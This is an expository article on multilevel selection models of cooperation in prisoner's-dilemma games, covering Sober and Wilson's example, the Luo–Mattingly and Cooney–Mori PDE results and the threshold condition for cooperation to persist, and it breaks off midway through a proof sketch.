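# Multilevel selection and the long-run fate of cooperation in prisoner's-dilemma-type games

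## How can competition between groups favour cooperation?

Multilevel selection is natural selection that works at two or more levels of organisation at once. Individuals compete within their group while whole groups compete with each other, so a trait can lose at the lower level and win at the higher one. Cooperation is the standard example. A cooperator bears a cost to help the rest of its group and leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour who takes the help and gives none, but a group full of cooperators does better than a group with few. The same conflict arises when a gene copies itself quickly at the expense of the cell that carries it, or when a cancer grows at the expense of the body. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) discusses both cases alongside human societies. Evolutionary game theory, which treats the payoffs of a game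 as rates of reproduction, can be used to work out which level of selection prevails.

A numerical example from *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, shows the conflict. Gildenhuys (2003) reprinted it in *The Evolution of Altruism* to criticise it. The example has two groups of 100 organisms, one with 20 cooperators and one with 80. Every organism has a baseline of 10 offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 of its own and adds 5 to its groupmates' total, shared equally among the 99.

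| | Mostly defectors | Mostly cooperators | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of cooperators at the start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per defector | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Size one generation later | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Fraction of cooperators one generation later | 0.184 | 0.787 | 0.516 |

Within each group, a defector leaves about one more offspring than a cooperator, so the fraction of cooperators falls in both groups. But that fraction rises in the population as a whole, because 80 of the 100 cooperators live in the group where everybody does well, while 80 of the 100 defectors live in the group where everybody does badly. The average cooperator therefore leaves more offspring than the average defector.

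Sober and Wilson describe this as a contest between two forces, one acting on individuals and one acting on groups. Gildenhuys objects that the calculation never uses a value for group fitness, and prefers to explain the result by the fact that most of the help goes to other cooperators. Both interpretations give the same numerical results.

The gain does not last if the two groups stay apart. Under the same rule, the overall fraction of cooperators rises to about 0.59 after eight generations, when the cooperative group makes up more than four-fifths of the population. It then falls towards zero as cooperators become rarer within that group. Sober and Wilson's model prevents this decline because the groups merge after each round and form again with new, uneven mixtures. In the models covered in later sections, groups instead make whole copies of themselves that replace other groups, while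 defectors spread inside every group.

### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each earn R (the reward), and two defectors each earn P (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, because T > R and P > S, yet two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.

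In the donation game, the simplest prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit b to the partner, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

To put such a game inside a group, Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, lets every member play against every other member. Write x for the fraction of cooperators in the group. If the group is large, the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector are

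π_C(x) = xR + (1 − x)S

π_D(x) = xT + (1 − x)P

Two quantities built from these payoffs carry most of the theory. The defector's advantage is the gap between them:

π(x) = π_D(x) − π_C(x) = (P − S) − (R − S − T + P)x

This is a straight line that runs from P − S in a group of defectors to T − R in a group of cooperators. Both ends are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so π(x) is positive for every x. The group payoff is the average over all members:

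G(x) = xπ_C(x) + (1 − x)π_D(x) = P + (S + T − 2P)x + (R − S − T + P)x²

Since G(0) = P and G(1) = R, a group made up entirely of cooperators always earns more than a group made up entirely of defectors. The functions π and G need not come from a game. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Daniel Cooney and Yoichiro Mori, 2021) uses general functions that share the main features of those above, and much of the theory still holds.

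For the donation game the payoffs are π_C(x) = bx − c and π_D(x) = bx, which gives π(x) = c and G(x) = (b − c)x. The benefit b has dropped out of the defector's advantage, because cooperators and defectors in the same group receive the same help. It remains in the group payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector is always exactly 1 ahead of a cooperator in its own group, and the group payoff is 2x. (In a group of N members the advantage is slightly larger, c + b/(N − 1), because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. That is why the gap in the table above is 1.05 and not 1.)

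These payoffs reproduce the reversal in the table. In a group with x = 0.8, cooperators earn 1.4 and defectors 2.4. In a group with x = 0.2, cooperators earn −0.4 and defectors 0.6. Over two such groups of equal size, the average cooperator earns 1.04 and the average defector 0.96. If the groups are closer together, at x = 0.7 and x = 0.3, the averages become 0.74 and 1.26, so cooperators lose overall as well as inside each group. Competition between groups acts only on the differences between them, and here a modest narrowing of those differences is enough to remove the cooperators' overall advantage. The negative payoffs do not matter, because adding the same constant to every payoff, as Sober and Wilson do with their baseline of 10, leaves π(x) and the differences in G(x) between groups unchanged.

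The donation game is special in that each extra cooperator adds the same amount to the group payoff. Cooney and colleagues relax this with a synergy term d, positive or negative, so that two cooperators each earn b − c + d and the other payoffs stay put. The two functions become

π(x) = c − dx

G(x) = (b − c)x + dx²

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as c − b < d < c. Above that range, mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator, and below it, two cooperators get less than two defectors. As cooperators become more common, the defector's advantage shrinks if d is positive and grows if d is negative.

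When d is negative, a group can also earn more with some defectors than with full cooperation. G(x) peaks at x = (b − c)/(−2d), which is below 1 when d < −(b − c)/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for any d between −2 and −1. At d = −1.5, for example, the group payoff is 2x − 1.5x², which peaks at about 0.67 when x = 2/3, while a group of cooperators earns only 0.5. This happens because a cooperator and a defector together earn 2, while two cooperators together earn 1, so a group does best with a good number of mixed pairs. In terms of the original payoffs, a mixed group earns most exactly when T + S > 2R.

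This also happens in real populations. Cooney cites experiments by Maclean and colleagues on yeast, in which some cells use resources to make invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugars, and others eat the products without making the enzyme. Under certain conditions, the fittest populations contained both kinds.

### What happens inside a single group

Suppose that individuals reproduce at rates equal to their payoffs. The number of cooperators then grows at rate π_C(x) and the number of defectors at rate π_D(x), and the fraction of cooperators obeys the replicator equation:

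dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)) = −x(1 − x)π(x)

The factor x(1 − x) measures how mixed the group is. A group with only one type cannot change, since offspring resemble their parents. Cooney and colleagues note that the same equation also describes social learning, in which individuals copy the behaviour of those who do better instead of breeding.

In a prisoner's dilemma, π(x) is positive everywhere, so x falls whenever the group contains both types. The rate of change is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so x cannot settle at a value in between. Every group that starts with even a few defectors therefore ends up with only defectors.

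The equation has an exact solution for the donation game, in which the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct). With c = 1, a group that starts at x = 0.99 reaches one half after about 4.6 units of time and 0.01 after about 9.2. Over that period the group's payoff, 2x, falls from 1.98 to 0.02, even though defectors earn more than cooperators at every moment. These times don't depend on b, so cooperation collapses as quickly when its benefit is a hundred times its cost as when the benefit barely exceeds the cost.

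A group made up entirely of cooperators stays that way, but a single defector is enough to start the decline. While defectors are rare, their share grows at rate π(1) = T − R, and the decline can take a long time. A group that starts with a cooperator share of 0.9999 needs 9.2 units of time to fall to one half, twice as long as a group that starts at 0.99, and the delay grows without limit as the starting share approaches 1. This delay matters a great deal once groups can copy themselves in the meantime.

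### From Darwin to explicit models

Charles Darwin reasoned in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but that a rise in the standard of morality would give "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the founders of mathematical population genetics (Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright) knew that selection between groups could in principle favour altruism but doubted that it mattered much in practice. Many ecologists and students of animal behaviour in the middle of the twentieth century, including Konrad Lorenz, took it for granted that evolution produces what is good for the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards explicitly invoked group selection in a 1962 book, which proposed that animals limit their own breeding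 so as not to exhaust their food. According to Wilson and Wilson (2008), who defend group selection in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, he knew that selection within groups would often oppose such restraint but assumed that selection between groups would usually prevail.

John Maynard Smith objected in 1964, as did George C. Williams in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Williams agreed that only selection between groups could produce adaptations for the good of groups, but argued that such adaptations "do not, in fact, exist". The objection rested on what Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within", in which one selfish mutant in a group of altruists is enough to start the slide to x = 0 described above. Critics added that individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, so the slide should be over before selection between groups has had time to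 act. The mathematical models of the period also seemed to show an effect of group selection only for a narrow range of parameter values. W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, also from 1964, offered another explanation of altruism, through help to relatives who carry the same genes. How far the two theories differ is still disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* dates the revival of group selection to the second half of the 1970s, when David Sloan Wilson, Michael Wade and others returned to it with new models and laboratory experiments on flour beetles.

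Much of this quarrel depended on quantities that the verbal arguments left vague, such as how fast groups reproduce compared with individuals and how much groups differ. Mathematical models make these quantities explicit. In the 1980s the population geneticist Motoo Kimura wrote an equation for how the distribution of group compositions changes across infinitely many groups, when one gene variant spreads within groups and another helps groups to spread. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled games in a finite number of groups that can split when they grow too large, and asked when a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators.

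Shishi Luo's *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2014) presents a minimal model of the conflict between selection within groups and selection between groups. One type of individual reproduces at rate 1 and the other at the faster rate 1 + s, whatever the make-up of their group, and each group reproduces at a rate proportional to its share of the slower type. When there are very many groups and each is very large, a single deterministic differential equation describes the density of groups. The donation game has the same structure as Luo's model, since defectors have a constant advantage and the group payoff rises linearly with the share of cooperators. Cooney's 2018 paper replaced Luo's constants with payoffs from a general game, which allowed cases that Luo's model could not represent, such as a defector's advantage that grows as cooperators become common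 and a group payoff that is highest for a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

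## How is selection at two levels written as one equation?

The theory starts from a random process in a finite population, where individuals within groups, and groups themselves, reproduce and die one at a time. Chance matters less as the population grows, and in the limit a single deterministic equation describes how the mix of groups changes.

### Births and deaths at two levels

Cooney models M groups of N individuals each. In a group with i cooperators, so that x = i/N, each cooperator gives birth at rate 1 + w_I π_C(x) and each defector at rate 1 + w_I π_D(x). Everyone shares the baseline rate of 1. The intensity of selection within groups, w_I, sets how much a payoff changes a birth rate, and it must be small enough to keep every rate positive. A newborn has its parent's type and replaces a random member of the same group, so the group always has N members. Population geneticists call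 this rule a Moran process.

The number of cooperators rises by one when a cooperator gives birth and a defector dies, and falls by one in the opposite case. The rates are

i → i + 1: i(1 − i/N)(1 + w_I π_C(i/N))

i → i − 1: i(1 − i/N)(1 + w_I π_D(i/N))

For example, in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w_I = 0.1, a group of 100 with 50 cooperators gains a cooperator 26.25 times per unit of time and loses one 28.75 times. Most of these 55 changes cancel out, leaving a net loss of 2.5 cooperators.

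Groups reproduce by a similar rule. A group with cooperator fraction x copies itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G G(x)), and the copy replaces a randomly chosen group. The parameter w_G is the intensity of selection between groups, and Λ is the baseline rate of group copying. If Λ = 0.01, a group copies itself about once every hundred generations of its members. Cooney and colleagues point out that this does not require births or deaths, because a group could also replace its own mix of behaviours with another group's.

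### Balls in urns

Luo's 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic methods for multiscale evolutionary dynamics*, introduced a way to picture the process as balls in a row of N + 1 urns, numbered from 0 to N. Each ball is a group, and the number on its urn is the group's count of cooperators.

Luo and Mattingly (2017), in *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales*, illustrate this with three groups of three, which have 3, 0 and 2 cooperators and so are balls in urns 3, 0 and 2. If a defector in the group with 2 cooperators gives birth and a cooperator there dies, that group's ball moves from urn 2 to urn 1. If the all-cooperator group then copies itself and replaces the all-defector group, a ball disappears from urn 0 and a new one appears in urn 3. Events at both levels are now moves of balls along a single row of urns, which Luo says in *Research statement* simplifies the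 analysis a good deal.

An individual birth moves a ball by at most one urn, possibly into an empty one. A group birth can move a ball any distance, but only to an urn that already holds a ball. Competition between groups can therefore make more copies of a cooperative group but can't produce a group more cooperative than any that already exists.

### Many groups, then large groups

We can track the share f_i of balls in urn i instead of every ball. Each event changes a share by 1/M, and the number of events per unit of time is proportional to M. The average rate of change therefore doesn't depend on M, but the variance that chance adds per unit of time is proportional to M × (1/M)², which is 1/M. As the number of groups grows, the shares follow their average course more closely.

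Competition between groups then changes f_i at the rate

Λ w_G f_i [G(i/N) − Σ_j f_j G(j/N)]

Each group in urn i makes copies at rate Λ(1 + w_G G(i/N)). It disappears when a copy of another group replaces it, which happens at the average copying rate across the population. The baseline is the same in both rates and cancels, leaving only the difference between the group's payoff and the average payoff.

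As the group size N also grows, the cooperator fraction x becomes continuous, and the density u(t, x) replaces the shares f_i. Births and deaths within a group lower x at the average rate w_I x(1 − x)π(x), which doesn't depend on N. They also cause genetic drift, which is random change in x with a variance of about 2x(1 − x)/N per unit of time. Drift appears in the equation as a second-derivative term with a factor of 1/N, so it vanishes as N grows.

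In the group of 100 with 50 cooperators, selection lowers x by 0.025 per unit of time, while drift typically moves it up or down by about 0.07. In a group of 10,000, selection has the same effect, but drift moves x by only about 0.007. Over longer periods, the effect of selection grows faster than that of drift, which grows only with the square root of time. As a rule of thumb, drift is negligible when N times w_I is much larger than 1, provided payoff differences are around 1, as they are here.

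What remains, after measuring time in units of 1/w_I, is

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)π(x)u] + λu[G(x) − ∫₀¹ G(y)u(t, y)dy]

with λ = Λw_G/w_I.

### What each term does

The first term on the right describes competition within groups. It moves groups towards x = 0 at speed x(1 − x)π(x), the speed at which the replicator equation moves a single group. It does not add or remove groups. The density at a given x rises if groups arrive from higher x faster than they leave for lower x.

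The second term describes competition between groups. Groups with an above-average payoff become more common and those below average become rarer, but this term does not change any group's composition. The integral is the average group payoff in the whole population, so the change at one value of x depends on the groups at every other value, which makes the equation non-local. The total density stays at 1 because gains and losses relative to the average cancel and the speed of movement is zero at both ends of the scale.

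Multiplying the equation by x and integrating shows what happens to the average fraction of cooperators. For the donation game, it changes at the rate

λ(b − c) × (variance of x across groups) − c × (average of x(1 − x))

Luo and Mattingly use the same formula for their model, in different units. The variance measures how much groups differ, and x(1 − x), as before, measures how mixed each one is. With b = 3 and c = 1, two equally common kinds of group at x = 0.8 and x = 0.2 have a variance of 0.09 and an average x(1 − x) of 0.16. Cooperation rises at that moment if 0.18λ is more than 0.16, so λ has to exceed about 0.89. If the two kinds are at 0.7 and 0.3, λ has to exceed about 2.6. The payoff comparison in the previous section corresponds to λ = 1, and cooperators came out ahead in the first pair and behind in the second. These thresholds hold only for the moment, since both the variance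 and the mixing change as the groups do.

λ increases when groups copy themselves more often, when payoffs affect the copying of groups more, or when payoffs affect the births of individuals less. Suppose a group copies itself once in a hundred generations, so that Λ = 0.01, and take w_G = 0.5 and w_I = 0.001. Then λ = 5. The critics of the 1960s were right that individuals reproduce much faster than groups, but this alone doesn't make λ small, because selection among the individuals may be weak. It does put a demand on group size: by the rule of thumb above, these groups need far more than 1,000 members before the equation can ignore drift.

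λ is also not the ratio of group births to individual births at a given moment. That ratio shifts with the make-up of the population in Luo's model, as *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes, while λ stays constant.

### Luo's model and the donation game

Luo's 2014 model is the simplest case of the equation. Defectors have a constant advantage s, and a group copies itself at rate w(1 + rx). Here r is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group, and w is the rate of group events relative to individual events. Luo and Mattingly intend the model to describe viruses as well as social dilemmas. In the virus case, the hosts are the groups and a slow-replicating strain is the cooperator. A fast-replicating strain takes over inside its host, but a host too ill to move about infects fewer others.

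Measuring time in units of 1/s turns the general equation into

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)u] + λ_L u[x − average x]

with λ_L = wr/s. Four parameters (s, r, w and the speed of time) have become one.

The donation game, with π(x) = c and G(x) = (b − c)x, fits the same form. Measuring time in units of 1/c gives exactly Luo's equation with

λ_L = λ(b − c)/c

With b = 3 and c = 1, λ_L is 2λ. Results for Luo's model therefore also hold for the donation game, with the strength of competition between groups multiplied by the ratio of net benefit to cost. The conversion doesn't work for other prisoner's dilemmas, because adding the synergy term d makes π(x) vary with x and makes G(x) nonlinear.

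### Following one lineage of groups

The equation looks hard to solve, since the average payoff that drives it depends on the solution. Two steps get round this.

Begin with a group at some starting point x₀ and follow it, together with all its copies. Since copies are exact, they all change in step, and their common composition follows the replicator equation for a single group. The path that x traces is a characteristic curve of the equation for u. Along it, the lineage slides towards defection while its number of groups changes according to its payoff. Luo and Mattingly write this out for a population with a finite list of compositions. If x_k is the composition of lineage k and a_k is its share of all groups, then

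dx_k/dt = −x_k(1 − x_k)

da_k/dt = λ_L a_k(x_k − Σ_j a_j x_j)

A lineage grows for as long as it is more cooperative than the average. How fast it slides doesn't depend on any other lineage.

The remaining difficulty is the average, which ties all the lineages together. But at any moment the equation subtracts the same average from every group's growth rate, so it affects only the total and not the proportions. One can therefore leave it out, solve

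∂v/∂t = ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)π(x)v] + λG(x)v

and divide v by its total at the end to get u. This equation is linear, so one can follow each starting composition separately and add up the results. It also has a biological meaning of its own. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* interprets it as a population in which groups reproduce and none are ever replaced, as might suit dividing cells or social groups that split.

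In Luo's model the sum comes out neatly. A lineage that starts at x₀ and has reached x has multiplied by the factor

[(1 − x)/(1 − x₀)]^λ_L

compared with an all-defector group, which in the linear equation doesn't multiply at all. Take λ_L = 2, and suppose that one group in 1,000 starts at x₀ = 0.99 while the others contain only defectors.

| Time | Cooperators in the lineage | Lineage has multiplied by | Lineage's share of groups | Cooperators in the population |
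|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 2,500 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

Cooperators rise from a thousandth of the population to more than a third, then fall back to almost none. By the end, nine in ten groups descend from the cooperative one, but nearly all their members are defectors. The factor can never exceed (1/0.01)², or 10,000, because the lineage's payoff keeps falling as it loses cooperators. Luo and Mattingly make the general point that a population of defectors that receives a tiny share of very cooperative groups may go on an arbitrarily large excursion before it returns.

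A different start gives a different outcome. Suppose that every composition from 0 to 1 is equally common at first, which is another case that Luo and Mattingly solve exactly. For λ_L = 3, the linear equation has the solution

v(t, x) = e^(2t)[e^(−t) + x(1 − e^(−t))]

Dividing by its total gives

u(t, x) = 2[e^(−t) + x(1 − e^(−t))]/(1 + e^(−t))

At t = 0 this is a flat line at height 1. The line then tilts, and in the long run it becomes u = 2x and average cooperation rises from one half to two thirds. Cooperation persists even though every lineage, except one made up only of cooperators, moves towards defection. This is because a uniform start includes groups arbitrarily close to full cooperation, and the closer a group starts, the longer its lineage multiplies before it collapses. Whether cooperation lasts depends on λ and on how many groups start near x = 1.

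### What Luo and Mattingly proved

The argument above, in which M grows first and N second, is heuristic. Luo and Mattingly gave a proof for Luo's model. They draw the starting composition of each group independently from the same distribution and show that, as M and N both grow, the random distribution of groups converges to the solution of the equation over any fixed period. In their theorem, M and N can grow in any order or proportion, so taking the limits one after the other is only a convenience.

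First, the random process can't fluctuate too much, because an individual birth changes the average of any smooth quantity by an amount of order 1/(MN) and a group birth by an amount of order 1/M. This guarantees that some sequence of ever larger populations has a limit. Second, any such limit must solve the equation, because the remaining random part shrinks like 1/M and the drift term like 1/N. Third, the equation has only one solution for each starting distribution. If two solutions start out the same, the gap between them at any time is at most a constant times the gap accumulated so far, so the gap stays at zero.

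The proof covers Luo's constant and linear rates. Cooney's derivation for general games is heuristic, but the proof mainly requires the rates to be bounded and smooth, and payoffs meet both conditions.

A more important limit is that the theorem holds only over a fixed stretch of time. A finite population without mutation always ends up with one type, because each group eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, and then one kind of group replaces the other. But the equation allows the two types to coexist forever. Luo and Mattingly sketch an argument, though not a full proof, that a large finite population can stay close to such a mixture for a very long time, and that this time grows without limit as M and N do. When the equation predicts that cooperation persists, this is best read as meaning that it lasts a long time in a large population.

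Luo and Mattingly proved a second limit theorem, in which chance doesn't disappear. Selection weakens as the population grows, with the defectors' advantage s shrinking in proportion to 1/N and the group advantage r in proportion to 1/M, while N/M approaches a constant. Time also runs N times faster, which gives genetic drift long enough to matter. In the limit, drift inside groups and chance in which groups get copied are as important as selection. The distribution of groups keeps changing at random, following a Fleming–Viot process, so two runs from the same start can end differently. The theorem suits populations where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly.

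They also considered selection that is weak at one level and strong at the other. If it is weak among individuals and strong among groups, with nothing else adjusted, the limit is deterministic, and the groups with the most cooperators at the start take over before the defectors inside them have time to spread. For both levels to matter, selection has to be of similar strength at each, or the weaker level has to run on a faster timescale. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) studies a case between the two limit theorems, in which individual groups still drift at random but the population of groups is so large that chance does not affect it.

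### What the equation assumes

Several simplifications go into the birth–death process, and the equation inherits all of them.

- Groups copy themselves exactly. A daughter group has the same x as its parent, whereas a real group that splits in two would usually produce unequal halves. Groups also never merge or mix, as they do in Sober and Wilson's model.
- Every group has the same fixed size, and the number of groups is fixed as well. A cooperative group does better by making more copies, and never by growing larger.
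- Nobody migrates. A defector can't enter an all-cooperator group from outside, so such a group is safe for ever.
- There is no mutation. Offspring always resemble their parents, and a type that has vanished from the population can't come back.
- Any group can replace any other. Groups have no neighbours, and a group's success depends only on its own composition and the average of the whole population.

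Cooperation persists in the uniform example only because some lineages stay very close to x = 1 for a very long time, which depends heavily on the absence of migration and mutation. A small, steady inflow of defectors into every group would shorten that time, however slowly defection spreads within groups.

The model also assumes two types of individual, but this is easier to change. According to Luo, three or more types would need urns on a lattice instead of in a row, and a second coordinate could likewise track group size. Other mathematicians had studied broader models before Luo and Mattingly published theirs. For example, Donald Dawson and Andreas Greven allowed migration, mutation and infinitely many levels of organisation, and Sylvie Méléard and Sylvie Roelly let the sizes of host and pathogen populations vary. Luo and Mattingly note that the long-term behaviour of these models is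 harder to determine.

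## When does cooperation die out, and when does it persist?

The strength of between-group competition needed for cooperation to persist depends on how sparse groups are near x = 1 at the start.

### Measuring the start near full cooperation

The starting population has Hölder exponent θ near x = 1 if the share of groups that start within a small distance z of x = 1 shrinks in proportion to z^θ as z goes to zero. To find θ, one can divide this share by z^Θ for a trial exponent Θ. As z goes to zero, the ratio tends to zero if Θ is below θ and to infinity if Θ is above it. At Θ = θ, it tends to the Hölder constant, C.

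The density θ(1 − x)^(θ − 1) is the simplest case, because the fraction of groups within z of full cooperation is exactly z^θ. The density is uniform when θ = 1. When θ = 2 it is 2(1 − x), which falls to zero at x = 1, and when θ < 1 it grows without limit as x approaches 1.

| Start | θ | Groups with at least 99% cooperators | Groups with at least 99.99% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of groups all cooperators, the rest uniform | 0 | 2% | 1% |
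| Density 0.5(1 − x)^(−0.5) | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Density 2(1 − x) | 2 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Uniform between 0 and 0.9, none above | infinite | 0 | 0 |

θ depends only on what happens as z goes to zero. Suppose that one group in a thousand comes from the uniform start and the rest from the density 2(1 − x). The share within z is then about 0.001z + z². Once z is below 0.001 the first term is the larger, so the mixture has θ = 1, as if every group had come from the uniform start.

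### Why selection leaves θ unchanged

Let z = 1 − x be a group's distance from full cooperation. Near x = 1 the replicator equation becomes dz/dt ≈ π(1)z, so this distance grows like e^(π(1)t). Groups within z of full cooperation at time t therefore started within about ze^(−π(1)t) of it. These made up a share of about Cz^θe^(−θπ(1)t) of all groups at the start.

Each of these groups has meanwhile multiplied by about e^(λG(1)t), in the linear equation that leaves out the average payoff. The number of groups within z at time t is then roughly

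C e^([λG(1) − θπ(1)]t) z^θ

The power of z is the same as at the start, and only the constant in front has changed. Dividing by the total number of groups also changes only the constant. For example, the exact solution for a uniform start and λ_L = 3 has density 2/(1 + e^(−t)) at x = 1. This density rises from 1 toward 2, so it stays positive and finite, and θ stays at 1.

Competition between groups can make nearly cooperative groups more common, but at any finite time it can't change the exponent θ, which describes how fast their numbers thin out towards full cooperation (x = 1). Cooney checked this for one family of games in 2018 and conjectured that it held more widely. Cooney and Mori state it for all starting populations in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*. The exponent can differ only in the limit as time goes to infinity. If every group tends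 to full defection, no groups remain near x = 1 in the limit and θ jumps to infinity.

### The threshold as a race between growth rates

The calculation above also works for groups far from full cooperation. The groups that still have more than, say, half cooperators at a late time t are the ones that started within a constant times e^(−π(1)t) of x = 1. Their lineages have spent most of the time near full cooperation. Two rates therefore govern their number:

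- The share of starting groups that still qualify falls like e^(−θπ(1)t).
- Each lineage that still qualifies has multiplied like e^(λG(1)t).

Together they grow like e^([λG(1) − θπ(1)]t), while all-defector groups grow like e^(λG(0)t). Cooperation persists if the first rate is larger, which means

λ[G(1) − G(0)] > θπ(1)

The threshold is

λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)]

or θ(T − R)/(R − P) in terms of the payoffs. Cooney and colleagues describe it as an individual incentive divided by a group incentive. The numerator contains what a single defector gains in a group of cooperators, and the denominator is what an all-cooperator group gains over an all-defector group. A start with fewer groups near full cooperation raises θ and with it the strength of competition that cooperation needs.

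Luo and Mattingly proved the first result of this kind, for Luo's model, where the condition is λ_L > θ. Cooney extended it to prisoner's dilemmas with T = R + 2 and P = S + 1, for which the replicator equation has an exact solution. Cooney and Mori extended it without needing exact solutions to any smooth π and G for which defectors have an advantage in every group and all-cooperator groups earn more than all-defector groups. Above the threshold, an initial distribution with a single positive θ and a positive, finite Hölder constant converges to a steady-state density that contains cooperators. Initial distributions without a single θ also have a threshold, but they may not converge to a steady state.

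### The threshold in numbers

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, π(1) = 1 and G(1) − G(0) = 2. The threshold is therefore θ/2, which is 0.5 for a uniform initial density and 1 for the initial density 2(1 − x).

When groups' initial defector shares are distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, the persistence of cooperation depends on very few groups. A group has a cooperator majority at t = 10 only if it started with a defector share below 1/(1 + e^10), or about 0.000045. Only about one group in 22,000 meets this condition, so these groups must have multiplied about 22,000 times as much as all-defector groups to matter in the population as a whole. A lineage near full cooperation outgrows all-defector groups by a factor of e^(2λt), which is about 22,000 at t = 10 if λ = 0.5.

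The required λ is the same at later times. By t = 20, only one starting group in 485 million still has a cooperator majority, and at λ = 0.5 its lineage has pulled ahead by the same factor. If the starting density is 2(1 − x), the surviving share is already that small at t = 10, so the same lead has to build up in half the time, which requires λ = 1.

The table gives exact results for the uniform start once competition between groups is included.

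| λ | Lead of a nearly all-cooperator lineage at t = 10 | Groups with a cooperator majority at t = 10 | The same at t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.25 | 148 | 0.28% | 0.0019% |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 485 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 11 trillion | 75% | 75% |

At λ = 1, within-group and between-group competition balance exactly at every x, and the uniform distribution never changes. As each lineage moves towards defection, others that started closer to full cooperation replace it.

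The threshold also differs from the condition for cooperation to rise at a given moment. By the formula for the average fraction of cooperators in the previous section, a uniform population gains cooperators at first only if λ is above 1. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, cooperation falls from its starting level of one half but never dies out. Cooperation can also rise at first and then die out. This happens when λ = 1 and half the groups start at x = 0.8 and half at x = 0.2, because no group starts near full cooperation.

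For the donation game, the condition λ(b − c) > θc rearranges to

b/c > 1 + θ/λ

Cooney and colleagues present this as a simple rule for the evolution of cooperation. With a uniform initial distribution, the benefit must exceed 1.2 times the cost at λ = 5, 3 times at λ = 0.5 and 11 times at λ = 0.1 for cooperation to persist. Within a single group, cooperation dies out at any ratio of benefit to cost.

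In games with the synergy term d, the threshold is θ(c − d)/(b − c + d). Positive synergy lowers it by reducing the temptation to defect among cooperators and by raising the payoff of an all-cooperator group. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2θ at d = 0.5 and 5θ at d = −1.5.

### Why only the end points matter

The formula contains G(0), G(1) and π(1) but no term for groups that mix cooperators and defectors, because a declining lineage spends only a limited time at intermediate mixtures. In the donation game with c = 1, a group takes 9.2 units of time to fall from 99% cooperators to 1%, regardless of its starting composition. A lineage that still has a cooperator majority at t = 1,000 has spent all but the last few units of that time above 99%. Payoffs near x = 1 therefore compound for an unlimited time, while payoffs at intermediate mixtures apply for a fixed period and change the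 outcome only by a fixed factor.

That factor can be small even in the game with d = −1.5, in which mixed groups earn most. Lineages pass through the peak in group payoff as their share of cooperators falls, and Cooney and Mori bound the resulting gain by adding up the excess of G(x) over G(1) along the whole path. In this game the bound is a factor of e^(0.217λ). At λ = 5, the threshold for a uniform start, a lineage gains at most a factor of about 3 over growth at rate λG(1), however long it lasts.

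If all-cooperator groups earn no more than all-defector groups, competition between groups cannot sustain cooperation, however strong it is. In Cooney's family of games, this happens at the limit where R falls to P and the group payoff becomes x(1 − x), up to a constant. Groups with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors then do best, but cooperation still dies out for every λ if the initial distribution has a positive θ.

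For a similar reason, the threshold does not depend on π(0) = P − S, the defector's advantage in groups of mostly defectors. This advantage affects how fast a group loses its last cooperators, but by then the lineage has done most of its multiplying. Two prisoner's dilemmas with the same T, R and P therefore have the same threshold, even if cooperators lose far more to defectors in one than in the other.

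### Proving that cooperation dies out below the threshold

The argument so far has used approximate growth rates. Cooney and Mori make it rigorous by bounding both competing rates. They prove that, for any small level δ, such as 1%, the share of groups with a cooperator fraction above δ tends to zero.

1. A group above δ at time t must have started within a constant times e^(−π(1)t) of full cooperation. For any exponent Θ slightly below θ, the share of such groups at the start is at most a constant times e^(−Θπ(1)t).
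2. No lineage can multiply by more than a constant times e^(λG(1)t). In the linear equation, the number of groups above δ is therefore at most B e^([λG(1) − Θπ(1)]t), for some constant B.
3. Some groups start below a level short of full cooperation, and after a certain time all of these have fallen below a tiny level w. From then on they multiply at a rate of at least λG_w, where G_w is the lowest group payoff between x = 0 and x = w. The total number of groups is therefore at least A e^(λG_w t), for some constant A.
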